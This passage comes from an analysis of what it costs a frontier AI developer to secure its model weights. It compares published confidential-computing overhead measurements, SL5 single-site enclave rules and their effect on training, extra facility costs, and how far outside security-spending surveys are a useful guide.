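| Asad and Grunseid | Running a small model on one chip with standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training with 16-bit numbers on eight chips | 10–12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training with 8-bit numbers on eight chips | 20% |
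| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning all of a 70-billion-weight model on eight chips | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on eight chips | 30% |
| NVIDIA | Running a 397-billion-weight model | 1–7.5% |

The second set of results comes from Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, and the last from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. All three sets of tests come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. All three show that the protection can slow down running a model only slightly if the software is well adapted. The results for training differ more, partly because the companies tested different tasks and programs. Verma and Drean also ran each training test only once with the protection on and once with it off.

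Older results show how quickly such figures go out of date. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, put the overhead below 7 per cent for most typical queries on the previous generation of chips. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four accelerators took 8.68 times as long on average with confidential computing, but they had to imitate the encryption in software because Nvidia had not released drivers for protected training across several chips. A developer relying on that estimate would have rejected a protection that later tests found to add about 10 to 30 per cent overhead.

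How much confidential computing slows a developer's work also depends on how the developer uses its chips. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a single accelerator that kept loading different models. It handled 45 to 70 per cent more work without the protection, so the protection cut throughput by 31 to 41 per cent. Every change of model sent the weights across an encrypted link. A developer that keeps its models loaded avoids most of that slowdown.

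### How much of the compute to protect

Suppose the hypothetical developer spends half of its $20 billion on training and half on running models. With a 12 per cent overhead on training and 3 per cent on running models, confidential computing would cost $1.5 billion a year ($1.2 billion plus $300 million). If the training overhead were 21 per cent instead, the total would be $2.4 billion. If the training overhead stayed at 12 per cent but poorly adapted software raised the overhead on running models to 35 per cent, the total would be $4.7 billion. Hiring engineers to adapt that software could therefore save $3.2 billion a year, probably far more than their salaries.

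Even the $1.5 billion is more than this developer should spend in its own interest. After it has spent $347 million on other protections, its remaining expected loss is $447 million a year, so removing all of that risk would be worth at most that much. The developer would do better to protect only the systems that hold its most valuable model. If those systems used a fifth of the compute, with the same mix of work, the overhead would be $300 million, which the developer could justify if it removed at least two-thirds of the remaining risk.

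Counting the harm to others changes the answer. If the loss to society were $100 billion, the remaining expected loss would be about $4.5 billion, and protecting all of the compute would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just over a third. None of these tests measured how much the protection reduces risk. Asad and Grunseid say they measured speed and did not check whether the protection would hold against an attacker.

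These figures slightly overstate the cost, because an accelerator uses less electricity when idle. They also leave out other overheads, such as monitoring. At OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent, monitoring $5 billion worth of inference would cost the hypothetical developer another $1 billion.

### Training across machines and sites

The training figures above come from single machines with eight accelerators, while frontier training runs use thousands. Normally, a network card can move data directly into the memory of an accelerator in another machine. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential computing on Blackwell blocks this, so the data must pass through the main processors of both machines and the slower encrypted links on either side. They did not measure the resulting slowdown. Lee and colleagues expected the main processors' encryption work to become the biggest bottleneck when training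 spread beyond one machine. Developers therefore cannot assume that a 12 per cent overhead on eight chips will stay at 12 per cent on thousands.

Newer hardware may reduce the problem. A standard called TDISP would let accelerators and network cards exchange encrypted data without the detour, but the system Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a rack of 72 accelerators. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models", but a developer should wait for independent measurements before relying on that claim in its budget.

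The draft SL5 standard is stricter. It would require a Weight Enclave to fit inside one facility, and any data above the enclave's outbound limit to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

Sites that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights, often after every step. Suppose each update is 2 terabytes, the size of the weights in the earlier example, and no more than 100 gigabytes can leave a site each day. Sending one update over the network would take 20 days. A van could deliver updates on disks every day, but if each training step takes ten seconds, the sites would complete 8,640 steps between deliveries. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning could work with one exchange a day, but nobody knows whether the resulting model would be as good.

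The rule is much less of a problem for a finished model, because a courier has to carry the weights to each site only once. Its main drawback is therefore that it slows training. If the developer's compute is split evenly between two sites, a run that would take three months on both would take six on one. The second site could do other research in the meantime, but the extra three months could use up most or all of the lead that Brundage thinks any company has over its closest competitor.

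A developer can avoid this delay by putting more of its compute in one place from the start. That makes site selection a security decision, and the developer has to make it before it knows how strict the final standard will be.

### Facility costs and outside benchmarks

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would equal the hypothetical developer's compute budget for a year. But he does not separate the cost of security from that of the buildings, power and chips that any large data centre needs, and a security budget should include only the extra cost of security.

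Suppose an SL5 facility costs $30 billion and an ordinary one with the same capacity costs $25 billion. Spread over five years, the extra $5 billion comes to $1 billion a year, the same as losing 5 per cent of throughput on $20 billion of annual compute spending. If that spending grew to $80 billion a year and the facility were still large enough, the extra cost would fall to 1.25 per cent of compute spending. The facility may stay large enough for years if it only has to store and run the most valuable model, but if it also has to train each successor, it may need to grow with the compute budget, and the extra cost would then not fall as a share of spending.

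Surveys of ordinary companies' security spending are a weak guide to how much a frontier AI developer should spend. They usually report security as a share of the information technology (IT) budget, but most companies don't spend billions of dollars a year on accelerators or expect leading states to attack them. Their losses are also much smaller. Choi cites an IBM figure of $4.88 million for the average cost of a data breach in 2024, about one two-thousandth of the $10 billion loss in the example. If a survey found that companies spent 10 per cent of their IT budgets on security, the same share of $20 billion in compute spending would be $2 billion. That equals the developer's whole expected loss without extra protection, so the spending would break even only if it eliminated the risk of theft.

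Jeffrey Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which is at least an estimate for the right kind of company. A third of a $20 billion annual budget would be about $6.7 billion, but the guess does not show how much of that would be purchases, staff or lost research.

A developer's security headcount would be even harder to interpret. Suppose a developer employs 500 security specialists at a full cost of $1 million each a year, or $500 million in total. A 5 per cent loss of throughput from security measures would cost twice as much but would not change the headcount. To compare two developers' spending, an outsider would need to know how much compute each gives up for security and how many of its systems hold the weights.

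The cost of some useful measures barely depends on compute spending. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted gave their highest cost-effectiveness scores to a shared library of security tools and guidance, specifications for top-tier attack testing, and incident response plans. The paper discloses that some of its co-authors work for a company that sells such testing. Even so, a response plan costs about the same to write for a $20 billion compute budget as for an $80 billion one, so a developer has little reason to wait until its compute budget grows.
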